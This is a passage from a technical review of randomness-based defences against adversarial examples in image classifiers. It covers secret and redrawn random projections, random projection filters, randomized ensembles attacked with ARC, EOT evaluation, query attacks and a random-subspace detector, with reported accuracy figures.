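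The substitute can differ from the secret transform as long as the classifier labels its outputs correctly. $f(h_{\psi^*}(x))$ is then an ordinary differentiable network, so the attacker can run PGD on it and submit the results to the real system.

Rusu and colleagues tested the attack on Block Pixel Shuffle, an earlier defence by AprilPyone MaungMaung and Hitoshi Kiya that uses a secret key to rearrange the pixels within each block of an image. The defended network had 96.98% clean accuracy, and the most successful valid attacks previously known, with an $L_2$ budget, left it with 69%. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 0.00% in both the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms.

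Their own defence held up better. The substitute reached 95.35% clean accuracy, slightly more than the real system, and PGD reduced the accuracy of the substitute and classifier combined to 0%. When the adversarial examples were transferred to the real system, its accuracy was 35.32% at 8/255 and 61.23% with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. They do not claim that the classifier is robust, and these figures apply to an attacker who makes no queries. A plausible reason for the difference is that shuffling is linear, so a substitute can imitate it closely, whereas their own transform is nonlinear and loses information.

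Iijima and colleagues encrypted the images for their transformers with the same block-wise shuffling that Rusu and colleagues had defeated two years earlier. They wrote that attacks cannot break keyed defences unless the keys leak, but they did not try to fit a substitute for the encryption. For each transformer, the substitute could be a single 768 × 768 matrix applied to every patch, a small fitting problem by current standards. An attacker who knew the weights of all four members could fit the four matrices separately and attack the combined vote.

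### Recovering a secret projection matrix

The same approach works in principle for a random projection. If the attacker knows the layers $f_j$ that follow a secret $k\times d$ matrix $R_j$, they can train a substitute $k\times d$ matrix $M_j$ so that $f_j(M_jx)$ gives the right labels. For $k=64$ on MNIST, $M_j$ has 50,176 entries, and the attacker has 60,000 labelled images to fit them. After fitting one matrix for each member, the attacker can use the gradient of the whole ensemble as before, with $M_j$ in place of $R_j$.

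However, the attacker could not learn from this fit how $R_j$ acts on directions perpendicular to all the training images, because adding to $M_j$ any matrix $N$ with $Nx=0$ for every training image does not change the training loss. An untrained random matrix is especially weak in those directions. If the digits lay in an 86-dimensional subspace and $M_j$ matched $R_j$ perfectly there, the attacker would know on average 11% of the squared length of the member's gradient. A small $L_2$ perturbation would then raise the loss by about a third as much as a white-box one.

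Secrecy could therefore be useful for a random projection, more so than for a permutation, which is a far more restricted kind of matrix. This estimate is an unpublished calculation, and nobody seems to have tried the attack. Real digits also vary slightly outside any flat 86-dimensional subspace, which would give the attacker more information.

The matrix has to be unpredictable. In RP-Ensemble, each member's index is also the seed for its matrix, so anyone with the public code can regenerate all of them. Even a larger seed can be guessable. Some common random number generators accept only 32-bit seeds, which allow about 4.3 billion matrices. An attacker who knows the later layers can test a seed by generating its matrix and checking whether the member labels a few digits correctly with it. At a millisecond per seed, testing every seed would take one processor core about 50 days, or several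 hundred cores a few hours.

A physical device can avoid the problem of a short or stolen seed. In 2021 Alessandro Cappelli and colleagues used an optical processor that encodes its input in a laser beam, sends the light through a scattering material and records the brightness with a camera. The output for an input $x$ is $|Ux|^2$, taken entry by entry, where $U$ is the random complex matrix that describes the scattering. Nobody chooses $U$, and the network's owner doesn't need to know it. They placed the device after a network's convolutional layers, as the Melbourne group had suggested for random projections.

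Ordinary training needs the gradient through $U$, so they instead used direct feedback alignment, which sends the error signal back through a different, fixed random matrix. In one study they added the optical layer to nine adversarially trained networks from RobustBench and reported higher robust accuracy against four attacks. When they removed parts of the defence one at a time, they found that hiding the parameters and training with direct feedback alignment both contributed to the gain.

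They also tested an attacker who has partly recovered $U$. The camera records brightness but not phase, so estimating $U$ is a phase-retrieval problem, for which good but imperfect algorithms exist. They reported that the defence remained effective against attackers who used these estimates. The networks already had adversarial training, though, so only the improvement over the original networks is evidence for the optical layer. Part of that improvement may come from giving the attacker a poor gradient.

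Suppose an attacker partially recovers a plain linear projection $R$, with the estimate $\hat R=cR+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,R'$, where $R'$ is an unrelated matrix of the same kind and $c$ is the estimate's correlation with $R$. If the attacker also has the right gradient $s$ for the later layers, each entry of $\hat R^{\top}s$ has correlation $c$ with the true pixel gradient. An FGSM step computed from the estimate then raises the loss by $c$ times the white-box amount on average.

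An estimate with a correlation of 0.5 is therefore half as useful to an attacker as the real matrix. Even a correlation of 0.1 helps, because on MNIST the white-box step is about 22 times as strong as the typical effect of random noise of the same size, and a tenth of that is still more than twice as strong as the noise. Unlike the secrecy of a cipher, this secrecy fails gradually as the estimate improves. The calculation does not directly apply to the optical layer, which is not linear.

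### What adaptive queries reveal

Theorists have studied a closely related problem outside image classification. A linear sketch compresses a long vector $x$ into a short summary $Ax$, where $A$ is a fixed random matrix with $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and computes answers to questions about $x$ from the summary alone. In *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, Hardt and Woodruff (2012) asked whether a sketch can stay accurate when an attacker uses its answers to choose new vectors.

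Their theorem concerns a very easy task. The system must answer 0 if the Euclidean length of $x$ is at most 1 and 1 if it is at least $B$, and may answer either way in between. For any $B\ge2$ and any sketch with at most $n-O(\log(nB))$ rows, an attacker who does not know $A$ can find a distribution of inputs on which the system fails with constant probability. The attack needs at most a polynomial number of queries in $r$ and $B$. The result holds however much computation the system uses, and it extends to answers that involve fresh randomness. They point out that cryptographic techniques can't prevent the attack, because it also runs in polynomial time.

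The attack works by learning the row space of $A$.

1. Send random Gaussian vectors of a suitable average length. By chance, some have slightly more of their length in the row space than others, and the system is more likely to call those long.
2. Collect the vectors that received the answer 1 and find the direction in which they vary most. This direction lies almost entirely in the row space.
3. Repeat the procedure with vectors nearly perpendicular to the directions already found, until only a few dimensions of the row space remain unknown.

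An attacker who knew the whole row space could easily complete the last step by choosing a long vector perpendicular to it. That vector has the same summary as the zero vector, so the system can't distinguish the two. Even if a few dimensions are still unknown to the attacker, the system has too little information left to answer reliably.

The original attack needs real-valued inputs of unlimited precision. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends it to integer matrices and integer inputs, again with a polynomial number of queries. This brings the attack closer to digital images, although its input values can be negative or much larger than pixel values, which range from 0 to 255.

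Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, studied how many queries it takes to break CountSketch, a sketch that picks out the largest entries of a vector. They broke its usual estimator with a number of queries on the order of the sketch size, and designed a more robust version that withstands a number quadratic in the sketch size.

*The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) showed that about $k^2$ queries are enough to attack a system that estimates lengths with any $k$-row matrix, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the accuracy required. Each query is a vector with one large entry and Gaussian noise in many of the others. The attacker multiplies each noise vector by the system's answer, +1 or −1, and adds up the results. The noise that happened to push the answers upwards accumulates, and the rest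 largely cancels.

Their guarantee is narrower than Hardt and Woodruff's. If the system answers most queries correctly, the final vector fools the estimator that is optimal for that matrix and kind of query, but not necessarily every other estimator. The proof also requires $n$ to be at least on the order of $k^2$. In experiments with Gaussian matrices of 100 to 1,000 rows, the attack worked when $n$ was only two to ten times $k$, and the error grew with the square root of the number of queries. Adding noise to the answers slowed the attack but reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

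An attacker can do essentially no better than the quadratic rate, because carefully designed estimators remain accurate for about that many adaptive queries. An attacker who has to choose every query in advance needs exponentially many queries in $k$ to find a bad input. So a secret projection protects very well against inputs chosen without feedback, but much less well once the attacker can see the answers.

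These theorems do not apply directly to a neural classifier. A length estimator has to be right about every vector, including pure noise, whereas a classifier only has to be right about images. The sketch attacks also search for large vectors that the system gets wrong, and these need not be close to an ordinary input. Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that the linear early layers of image networks might have a similar weakness, but they leave this as an open question and ran no experiments on classifiers.

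RP-Ensemble's first layer also has too many rows for the theorems, which cover only sketches with fewer rows than the image has pixels. The baseline receives the complete image, so it already accounts for as many rows as there are pixels, and the projections add more. A single projected member, or six members of 64 dimensions without the baseline, would have few enough rows.

Knowing the row space would still help against a single member. Let $x$ and $y$ be images with different labels, and let $\Pi_R$ be the orthogonal projection onto the row space of $R$. The altered image

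$$y'=y-\Pi_R(y-x)$$

satisfies $Ry'=Rx$, so the member gives it exactly the output it gives $x$. The attacker doesn't need to know the later layers. For an image pair chosen without regard to a 64-dimensional projection of MNIST, the required change has about 29% of the distance between the two images. For six members at once it is 70%. These changes are large by the usual standards and ignore the limits on pixel values, but they are certain to work if the member labels $x$ correctly.

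Learning the row space of one member takes relatively few queries if the system returns precise probabilities. The attacker can estimate the gradient at an image by changing the 784 pixels one at a time, which takes 785 queries. Every such gradient lies in the row space, so gradients at 64 suitable images will generally span it, which takes about 50,000 queries in total. This method fails against RP-Ensemble because the gradients of all the members and the baseline are mixed together. But the attacker can still run PGD on the mixed gradient, which takes 78,500 queries for 100 steps on one digit. Square Attack needs far fewer queries, with a standard limit of 5,000 per image in AutoAttack.

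All of these query attacks depend on the matrix staying the same from one query to the next. Hardt and Woodruff's attack uses up to $r$ rounds of queries, with each round depending on the answers to earlier ones, and they explain why it can't use many fewer. If an attack used substantially fewer rounds, the system could divide the rows of a Gaussian matrix into separate blocks and answer each round from a new block. What the attacker had learned about earlier blocks would then not help, and breaking the system would take more than a polynomial number of queries.

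## Projections drawn afresh at each prediction

A defender can also draw a new projection for each image the system classifies. The attacker may then know every trained weight and the distribution of the random matrices, but has to choose the perturbation before the system draws the matrix. The attacker therefore can't aim the perturbation at the directions that the matrix stretches, so the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma applies again. A leaked matrix doesn't help the attacker, because the next prediction uses a different one.

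RP-Ensemble can't redraw its projections at each prediction, because each of its networks is trained on inputs projected by one particular matrix. When the projection is redrawn, the layers after it have to work with any matrix from the distribution. They must therefore rely on features that every draw preserves, and an attacker can target those features. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the average prediction over all draws, $\mathbb E_R[f(Rx)]$, is itself a deterministic classifier, and argues that a fair test of a random defence should attack this average.

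### Random Projection Filters

Dong and Xu put the randomness inside a convolutional layer, which takes the dot product of each filter with every small patch of its input. They replace some of the filters with random ones and train the rest as usual. The entries of a random filter $r$ pixels wide have mean 0 and variance $1/r^2$. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, 48 of the 64 filters in the first layer of a ResNet-18 are random.

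The variance makes the layer preserve dot products on average. Let $[x]_c$ be the patch of image $x$ at position $c$. A random filter $F$ responds to the patches of two images $x$ and $y$ with values whose expected product is $[x]_c\cdot[y]_c/r^2$. Away from the border, each image value lies in $r^2$ patches, so adding up the positions gives

$$\mathbb E\sum_c\big(F\cdot[x]_c\big)\big(F\cdot[y]_c\big)=\frac1{r^2}\sum_c[x]_c\cdot[y]_c\approx x\cdot y .$$

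Averaging over many filters brings the result closer to this expectation. Convolution is linear, so a layer that preserves dot products also preserves distances. Dong and Xu's theorem bounds the probability of a large deviation when enough of the filters are random. The trained filters do not average out like this, and the number of random filters needed grows with the size of the trained weights. Dong and Xu therefore penalise those weights more heavily than usual, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.04% to 64.38%.

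Despite the name, these filters do not reduce the dimension. If they have the usual 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, the 48 random filters turn the 27 values in each patch into 48. So, as in the Melbourne experiment, the loss of off-surface directions can't explain any gain in robustness.

Making all 64 filters random lowered clean accuracy from 83.79% to 73.60%, which is still high for a network whose first layer changes at every prediction. Any fixed weighted sum of the random responses averages to zero over the draws, so the later layers must use quantities that vary little from draw to draw, such as the combined strength of the responses at each position. By the theorem, random projections preserve quantities of this kind.

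The adversarial training differs from the usual kind in that the algorithm runs ten PGD steps against one set of filters, then draws new filters before it updates the weights.

### What the random filters add to adversarial training

Dong and Xu compared their method with adversarial training alone and with two simpler kinds of randomness, one that adds noise to a layer's input and one that multiplies the input by noise. The table gives percentage accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All four networks had adversarial training. PGD and AutoAttack both used a budget of 8/255.

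| Randomness | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | DeepFool | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 81.84 | 52.16 | 0.35 | 47.69 |
| Added noise | 81.24 | 57.61 | 73.44 | 62.25 |
| Multiplied noise | 83.16 | 59.49 | 78.28 | 63.78 |
| Random filters | 83.79 | 61.27 | 79.43 | 64.38 |

An ordinary network would score close to zero, so adversarial training alone accounts for 85% of the final accuracy under PGD and 74% under AutoAttack. The random filters add 9.11 points under PGD and 16.69 under AutoAttack. Multiplicative noise adds nearly as much, so only 1.78 and 0.60 of those points, respectively, come from using random filters instead of another source of randomness.

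The advantage over noise was larger with a WideResNet-34-10. The random filters reached 63.71% accuracy under PGD and 68.71% under AutoAttack, compared with 58.47% and 60.55% for the better noise method and 55.06% and 52.24% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the filters raised AutoAttack accuracy from 24.48% to 42.88% and clean accuracy from 55.81% to 56.88%. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 with the filters scored 55.41% under 50 PGD steps, compared with 39.19% for adversarial training alone. The main paper doesn't report clean accuracy for ImageNet or any results for random filters without adversarial training.

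### One draw for the attack and another for the test

Dong and Xu describe their attacks as white-box. The attacker sees one set of random filters and computes a perturbation against it, but the system draws a new set before it classifies the perturbed input. In this report's terms, this is a transferred attack between two very similar networks, which share the 16 trained first-layer filters and every later layer.

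DeepFool's minimal perturbations fooled the deterministic network on almost every image. With random filters, the next draw moves the decision boundary slightly, and most of the altered images return to the correct side. The 79.43% accuracy in the DeepFool column is therefore little evidence of robustness to perturbations that go further past the boundary.

AutoAttack also lowered accuracy less than 20 steps of ordinary PGD did, which is suspicious because AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD. On the WideResNet the difference was five points. A likely reason is that AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has found a misclassified version, and the model may classify that version correctly with a new draw of the filters. Extending PGD to 100 steps barely lowered accuracy further. If the filters stay fixed during the attack, extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to one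 draw, which may not help against the next.

### Two medical-imaging studies

In *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis*, Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (2026) used random filters in Robust-MAIL, a network that combines several types of medical image. They placed the filters in many layers and added random noise to the attention maps, which determine how strongly the network weights each feature. They tested the network on six image collections, including skin lesions, chest X-rays and mammograms.

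Under PGD at 4/255, Robust-MAIL scored 65.6% on the skin lesions and 90.5% on the tuberculosis X-rays. With the random filters but without the attention noise, it scored 60.65% and 82.24%, and with neither it scored 0% and 2.58%. Scores that low suggest that the version with neither had no adversarial training. If so, part of the improvement attributed to the random components came from adversarial training.

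The attacks also have weaknesses. The stated PGD step of 10/255 is larger than the whole budget, so a single step can move a pixel from one limit to the other and the attack can't make fine adjustments. AutoAttack and Square Attack ran on a separate ResNet-101, so they are transferred attacks here. The training algorithm redraws the random components after computing each attack, as Dong and Xu's does.

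A second medical study, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026), retested Random Projection Filters as a baseline. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the filters scored 7.9 to 8.4 points higher than adversarial training alone on four medical collections. On chest X-rays, the scores were 82.5% with the filters and 74.2% with adversarial training alone. Dong and Xu's results show a gain in the same direction, but the stated protocol for the 2026 study's own network again holds the random filters fixed during the attack and redraws them for the test. Dhar, Xia and colleagues warn that attacks which average over the randomness have often defeated such defences.

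Their own network, HyCAS, combines redrawn filters with Gaussian smoothing, which can provide a certificate. Their second certificate rests on the claim that the whole network can at most double the length of a change to its input. But their argument gives this limit only for a single block of layers. A stack of $L$ such blocks could multiply a change by up to $2^L$, so the second certificate doesn't follow for a network of several blocks.

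### Averaging the gradient over many draws

The standard attack on a random defence is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend it for defences that transform the input at random. The attacker draws $M$ matrices at each PGD step, computes a gradient for each, and follows the average:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_R\big[L(f(Rx),y)\big]\approx\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_xL\big(f(R_ix),y\big).$$

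When an attacker averages the gradient over $M$ draws, the part that all draws share stays the same size, while the part that varies between draws shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$. An $L_\infty$ attack needs only the sign of the shared part at each pixel. Suppose that, at every pixel, the varying part is normally distributed with a standard deviation three times the size of the shared part. The table shows how often the average then has the right sign, and how much of the best possible single-step increase in the expected loss the attacker achieves.

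| Draws averaged | Noise relative to signal | Correct signs | Share of best increase |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.00 | 63% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 85% | 71% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| 100 | 0.30 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Researchers disagree on how many draws an evaluation needs, probably because some defences have noisier gradients than others. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found no significant gain beyond ten. *Stochastic Security* reports that most studies use about 10 to 30, but its own defence needed around 150 for a stable evaluation. In *DRIFT* (2025), going from 5 to 20 draws lowered a random defence's accuracy by 5.82 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy fell by 6.34 points between 10 and 20 draws, so stopping at ten would have overstated robustness.

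Averaging gradients over random draws does not always make the attack stronger. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports a random defence on which EOT did no better than ordinary PGD, evidently because a single draw gave a good enough direction. The defence was also stable under 1,000 attack steps and ten restarts, and gradient attacks did more damage than Square Attack, as expected when the gradients are informative.

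Some random defences have stayed reasonably accurate under EOT, but they also used adversarial training. *Learn2Perturb* (2020) tested three such defences on CIFAR-10 with 80 draws per attack step and measured accuracies of 48.65%, 51.19% and 53.34%. Dong and Xu measured a similar accuracy, 52.16%, for adversarial training without randomness, although the networks and attack settings differed.

Nobody seems to have published an EOT test of Random Projection Filters. Such a test would take little compute, since 20 PGD steps with 20 draws each on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images require four million forward and backward passes, under 4% of the number used to train the network. The other results suggest that a good part of the nine-point gain under PGD would disappear under EOT, but the feature-smoothing result is a reason to test this before assuming it.

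### Random changes to the input image

Defences that randomly alter the image itself have been attacked more thoroughly. In 2019, Edward Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a random selection of changes, such as rotation, blur, noise and JPEG compression, in random order. Some of these changes have no useful gradient, so in the original evaluation the researchers replaced them with small neural networks trained to imitate them.

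Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack that relied mainly on imitation networks left 52.32% accuracy. Treating every transformation as the identity during the backward pass lowered this to 36.49%, and using exact gradients wherever they existed lowered it to 25.24%. One reason the imitation networks did worse is that each of their output pixels depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they cannot reproduce a crop that moves pixels across a 224 × 224 image.

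They then used changes with exact gradients to build the most robust version they could, tuning the settings automatically. The table gives this version's accuracy as a percentage, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for Imagenette.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 81.12 | 89.04 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13 | 85.46 |
| Ordinary EOT attack | 33.83 | 70.79 |
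| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 29.91 | 6.34 |

AutoAttack was the weakest attack here too, so the AutoAttack scores for Random Projection Filters look even less reliable. The Imagenette results also show that an EOT attack can fail badly. The new attack kept the averaging but changed the loss and the optimiser, and the researchers attribute its success to the variance of the gradients. Even with adversarial training added, the defence did worse on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training without random changes.

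Yue Gao and colleagues argued in 2022 that clean accuracy conflicts with robustness when a defence randomly changes the input. Clean accuracy depends on training the network to give the same answer whichever change is made. The better the network learns this, the more likely it is that a perturbation that works under one change will also work under another. The same reasoning should apply to redrawn filters, since training with them also rewards the network for giving the same answer on every draw.

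### Choosing one member at random

An ensemble can train several members in advance and pick one at random for each prediction, which adds randomness without new matrices. RP-Ensemble could do this with its existing members. An attacker can average over a small set of members exactly, without sampling noise, but the usual attack can still fail for a different reason.

Dbouk and Shanbhag explain the problem in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). If the system picks member $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, its expected accuracy on an image is the total probability of the members that label it correctly. PGD increases the members' average loss rather than directly lowering this accuracy. For linear members, each step follows a weighted sum of their weight vectors, so PGD attacks a combined classifier that the system never uses.

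PGD on the average loss can fail even when a successful attack exists. Suppose two equally likely linear members have decision boundaries at a distance of 1 from the image, in perpendicular directions, and the attacker has an $L_2$ budget of 1.2. Moving straight towards one boundary fools that member and halves the expected accuracy. PGD instead moves diagonally, 0.85 in each direction, and fools neither. With the usual logistic loss, the diagonal point maximises the average loss at 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the point that fools one member.

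Their attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), works through the members one at a time:

1. Start with the member that the system picks most often.
2. Approximate that member as linear and find the shortest direction to its nearest decision boundary.
3. Add enough of this direction to the current perturbation to fool the member, then rescale to the permitted size.
4. Keep the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise, and move on to the next member.

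For neural networks, ARC repeats the whole cycle in small steps, because the linear approximation holds only near the current image. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for two-class linear members, if every member labels the image correctly and some perturbation within the budget fools at least one of them, ARC finds such a perturbation. PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee.

They tested ensembles of two networks made by boosted adversarial training, which Rafael Pinot and colleagues proposed in 2020. The first network has ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains on adversarial examples computed against the first. The table gives percentage accuracy on three datasets. The $L_\infty$ budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

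| Dataset | One network, PGD | Random pair, PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Under ARC, the apparent gain of 15 points on CIFAR-10 became a loss of five, and the same reversal occurred with four other architectures on that dataset. Ten random restarts made PGD slightly weaker, leaving 62.95% accuracy instead of 61.10%, because selecting perturbations by highest average loss does not always give the lowest accuracy. Under PGD, the pair did best when the system used the first network about 90% of the time, but under ARC it did best when the system used only the first.

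A random ensemble can be vulnerable even when its members resist attacks made on each other. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three public networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each labelled about 87% of the others' adversarial examples correctly but almost none of its own, so an attack on one member would leave the random ensemble with roughly 58% accuracy. PGD on the average loss reduced accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%. Far more images had a perturbation that fooled several members at once than the transfer tests suggested. A random choice among RP-Ensemble's members would also need to be tested with ARC, even if attacks on one member rarely fooled the others.

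### Why randomness does more against query attacks

A white-box attacker gets the gradient for every pixel from one backward pass, so averaging over 20 draws takes only 20 passes. A query attacker needs extra queries to average over draws. Square Attack, for example, changes part of the image and keeps the change if the score moves in the right direction. If the system draws new randomness for each answer, the attacker can't tell whether the change or the new draw moved the score.

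If a useful change moves the score by 0.01 and fresh randomness typically moves each answer by 0.05, a single comparison gives the right direction only about 56% of the time. To reach 90% reliability, the attacker has to average about 82 answers for each version of the image. A budget of 1,000 queries would then allow about 11 comparisons, far fewer than the attack normally makes.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. The table gives attack success rates in per cent against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 (lower is better for the defender). The perturbation budgets were 1.0 in $L_2$ and 0.05 in $L_\infty$. The Bandit attack estimates a gradient from the model's outputs when the input is changed slightly at random.

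| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Bandit, $L_2$ | Square, $L_2$ | Square, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 82.68 | 87.76 | 99.38 |
| Random noise on the image | 1 | 11.63 | 24.92 | 80.52 |
| Random noise on the logits | 0.6 | 12.53 | 20.98 | 64.09 |
| Random scaling of the logits | 0 | 4.15 | 12.76 | 47.31 |
| Gradient confusion, not random | 0 | 0.94 | 4.15 | 30.71 |

A little randomness stopped most of the $L_2$ attacks and barely lowered clean accuracy, and none of these defences needs retraining. The protection was weaker against the $L_\infty$ version of Square Attack. Noise on the image did not help against an $L_0$ attack that changes only a few pixels, which succeeded 82.9% of the time with the noise and 79.78% without it.

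The last row is Javeri and colleagues' own method, which makes calculated changes to the returned probabilities to lead the attacker in a poor direction. It did better than the random defences on this network, so randomness is not the only way to hinder query attacks and may not be the best. They also tested an ImageNet vision transformer against two adaptive versions of Square Attack, one of which averaged over random draws. The more successful version fooled the network on 36.19% of images with random scaling and 30.12% with gradient confusion.

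Averaging helps the attacker even when the total number of queries stays the same. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested attackers who averaged five or ten answers at each point and so took a fifth or a tenth as many steps. This weakened the random defences, though the one that added noise inside the network kept some advantage.

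Drawing new projections for each prediction also lets an attacker try the same image repeatedly. If an altered image fools the ensemble on one draw in ten, submitting it 20 times gives an 88% chance of at least one wrong answer. A system that accepts unlimited attempts, such as a content filter that lets a user upload the same picture again, would get much less protection than its accuracy on single attempts suggests. Reusing the same draw for identical images would make resubmission useless, but an attacker could get a new draw by changing one pixel slightly.

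## Detecting attacks by disagreement between random subspaces

A system that can detect and reject an attacked image doesn't have to label it correctly. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020; conference version 2022) use random projections for this purpose in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*. They project the internal activations of an ordinary trained network, rather than its input pixels, into several random subspaces and check whether the image resembles the same class in all of them. Their detector separated attacked images from clean ones well on small photographs, but they tested it only against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

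### From activations to a count

The detector reads the activations $z(x)$ of the layer just before the final classification layer. In a ResNet-18 there are 512 of them. To set up the detector, the researchers averaged these activations over clean images of each class $c$, which gives a class average $\mu_c$. For the main experiments they needed only about 400 clean images and no attacked ones. The detector then checks a new image in four steps:

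1. Run the network on the image and record $z(x)$.
2. Multiply $z(x)$ and every class average by a random Gaussian matrix $R_m$ with 16 rows.
3. Find the class $c_m$ whose projected average is nearest to the projected activations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the other matrices, and count how many of them give the most common class.

With $M$ matrices, the detector flags the image as adversarial when

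$$\max_c\ \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb 1[c_m=c]\;<\;\alpha .$$

A threshold of $\alpha=0$ flags nothing, and $\alpha=1$ flags every image on which the subspaces are not unanimous.

Suppose there are eight subspaces and $\alpha=0.8$, so at least seven must agree. A clean photograph of a cat is nearest to the cat average in all eight, and the detector accepts it. After an attack, the same photograph is nearest to the dog average in five subspaces, the cat average in two and the deer average in one. The agreement is 5/8, or 0.625, which is below $\alpha$, so the detector flags the photograph. Unlike the vote in RP-Ensemble, this count does not affect the label, which still comes from the original network.

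### Why attacked images divide the subspaces

Drenkow and colleagues argue that an attack mainly manipulates fragile features of the image, which matter more in some subspaces than in others. A rough calculation, not in their paper, shows when this should cause disagreement. Suppose the directions from $z(x)$ to two class averages are perpendicular. If one average is twice as far away as the other, a 16-dimensional projection makes the farther average appear closer only about 0.4% of the time, but if it is only 20% farther away, this happens 24% of the time. The detector therefore picks out images whose activations lie at similar distances from two or more class averages.

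With 128 dimensions, the projection would reverse even the 20% difference only 2% of the time, so the subspaces would nearly always agree. The researchers cite the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma as motivation, but the detector works because 16 dimensions are too few to preserve close comparisons reliably.

### Results

The usual measure of a detector is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of attacked images that the detector flags against the share of clean images that it flags, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

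With eight subspaces, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.98 across three network architectures, six attacks and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The table gives some of the ResNet-18 results. Targeted attacks aim at a particular wrong label, and the noise attack uses no gradients.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | SVHN, untargeted | mini-ImageNet, untargeted |
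|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 0.955 | 0.517 | 0.954 | 0.790 |
| PGD | 0.964 | 0.858 | 0.957 | 0.760 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.954 | 0.878 | 0.952 | 0.760 |
| Noise | 0.930 | – | 0.950 | 0.871 |

On mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, the AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.87, even with 32 subspaces and 2,000 clean images. Targeted attacks were also harder to detect, plausibly because they push the activations towards a single class, which makes the subspaces more likely to agree. On targeted FGSM examples, the detector was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.517 for ResNet-18 and 0.528 for ResNet-34. The paper does not explain this result.

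The evaluation included only successful attacks and clean images that the network labelled correctly. This is common practice, but it probably overstates the detector's performance. Clean images that the network gets wrong are often ambiguous, so predictions from different subspaces should differ more than usual on them and cause more false alarms.

An AUC of 0.96 also gives little information about how the detector would perform at a low false-alarm rate. If one image in a thousand is an attack, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms for every attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to report at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Drenkow and colleagues do not report this figure.

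The two rival detectors had AUCs mostly between 0.47 and 0.60, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage. Both are normally trained on attacked and clean images, whereas the researchers refitted them on only a few hundred clean images. One of them, which measures the Mahalanobis distance from the class averages, scored exactly 0.500 against every attack on one architecture, so that fit had probably failed. With ten times as much clean data, its AUC on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 rose from 0.50–0.55 to 0.83–0.89. Random subspaces still did better, at 0.95–0.97, but by a much smaller margin.

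### How many subspaces, and how large

Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.770 with two subspaces to 0.911 with four, 0.964 with eight, 0.976 with sixteen and 0.980 with thirty-two. Two subspaces can only agree or disagree, so there is only one useful threshold, and an AUC of 0.770 means that they disagreed on attacked images 54 percentage points more often than on clean ones. Adding subspaces helps because a larger number are less likely to all agree by chance. If each subspace is equally likely to assign an image to either of two classes, two subspaces agree half the time, but eight all agree less than 1% of the time.

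The next table shows how the AUC depends on the dimension of each subspace, with eight subspaces and a ResNet-18.

| Dimension | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, noise | SVHN, PGD |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.958 |
| 16 | 0.964 | 0.930 | 0.957 |
| 32 | 0.959 | 0.901 | 0.916 |
| 64 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.845 |
| 128 | 0.918 | 0.752 | 0.779 |

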